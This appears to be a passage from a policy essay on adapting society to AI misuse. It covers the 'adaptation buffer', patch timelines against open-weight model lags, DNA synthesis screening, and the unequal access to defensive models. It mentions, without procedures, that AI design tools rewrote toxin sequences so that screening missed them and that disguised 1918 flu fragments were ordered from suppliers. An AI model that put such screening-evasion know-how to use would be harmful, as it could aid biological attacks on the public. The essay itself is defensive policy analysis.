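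Controls on a given AI capability would have to cover large data centres at first, then single servers and eventually home computers, as the capability came to need less computing power. Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

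Toner wants governments to build defences during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous ability spreads widely. They can lengthen it by delaying the ability's spread for a while or by forecasting the ability earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with dangerous tasks. Toner supports keeping frontier models private at first, and she thinks chip controls are useful for limiting who can train them, but she objects to restrictions meant to last forever.

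*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. It covers measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For the German hospitals, police action against ransomware gangs might stop the attack from being launched, up-to-date servers could block it, and offline backups would let staff restore their records.

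Some of these defences could use AI. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) calls for models that learn what normal network activity looks like and react to anything unusual. Others, such as backups and stockpiles of masks, do not depend on AI.

### Four to eight months of patching

If a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw and an open-weight model can do the same four to eight months later, defenders have that long to find the flaws, write fixes and install them. Google's security team Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

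If the unpatched share halves every 55 days, the share left after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/55). The table shows how many systems would still be vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives.

| When the fix is ready | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| After 90 days | 69% | 32% | 15% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that defenders can use the closed model from the first day and find every flaw at once. Verizon also found about 8% of flaws still open after a year, whereas the formula gives 1%. The systems that stay unpatched longest are often the hardest to update, such as hospital scanners that run on old software.

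Publishing a fix also tells attackers where the flaw is, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has turned fixes into attacks. Attackers were already getting faster before open-weight models could do this. The security firm Mandiant found that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023.

Past cases show that some defenders are slow to act on warnings. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, but 59 days later the worm spread around the world and disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. After researchers disclosed a serious flaw in the widely used program Log4j in December 2021, a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

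Defenders can write fixes much faster than they install them. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. Browsers and phones that update themselves can install such repairs within days. Eight months is probably enough time for a well-run company to deal with most of the flaws that a new model finds, but four months is not enough for a hospital with a small technical staff.

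### Four to eight months of biosecurity

Many companies that make synthetic DNA voluntarily screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. In October 2023 President Biden ordered officials to write screening rules for federally funded research, and they published a framework six months later. From April 2025, researchers were due to buy only from companies that screen. That was 18 months after Biden's order, more than twice the longest lag. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

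Updating the screening software is quicker than writing rules, but it still takes time. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins in ways that the software often missed. They and screening companies spent about ten months on a correction, which still missed roughly 3% of the designs most likely to work. An open-weight model that trailed the frontier by eight months would have arrived before the correction was ready.

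In biology, defenders need to start preparing before the dangerous ability exists, so forecasting is more important than it is in software. Toner judged in spring 2025 that companies' tests already gave clear warning of models that could help novices make known pathogens. A government that acted on this warning then would have had more than a year and a half to prepare by December 2026, several times the measured lag.

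### Objections to relying on adaptation

Some defences take far longer to develop than the lag, even in an emergency. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later, faster than for any earlier vaccine. If a defence takes 18 months and the lag is six, attackers have a year in which the ability is public and the defence isn't ready. New abilities will also keep appearing before defenders have dealt with earlier ones. Toner accepts that adaptation could fail if several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, leaving out the risk of losing control of an AI system.

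Attackers need to find only one weak point. In a test approved by the FBI, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 DNA companies, and 36 sent them. A real attacker would have needed only a few careless suppliers. But most attacks require several steps. If a hospital has four independent layers of protection and each stops half of the attacks that reach it, about 6% get through all four. The benefit is smaller in practice because real layers are not fully independent, and one stolen administrator's password may open several. This objection to relying on defences is strongest where a single success would be catastrophic, as with a pandemic virus. The case for keeping the ability to help make such a virus out of published weights is also strongest there.

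The objection that protection is unequal is harder to answer. At the end of 2021, fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with more than 70% in rich countries. Access to the best defensive models is also unequal. In July 2026, only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5, so the adaptation period had not started for a clinic in Argentina or a ministry in Indonesia. Such defenders may not get a comparable model until someone publishes the weights, which gives attackers access at the same time.

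Rich countries could reduce this gap by giving foreign hospitals, software maintainers and emergency-response teams early access to closed models, subject to the same checks as American institutions. They could also share fixes before announcing the flaws. The new chip licences partly work against this, because Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil need computing power for their own defence. A Brazilian bank can still rent computing power from an American-owned data centre, because such centres are exempt from the licence requirement for these countries. But the bank then depends on a supplier that the American government can order to stop serving it.
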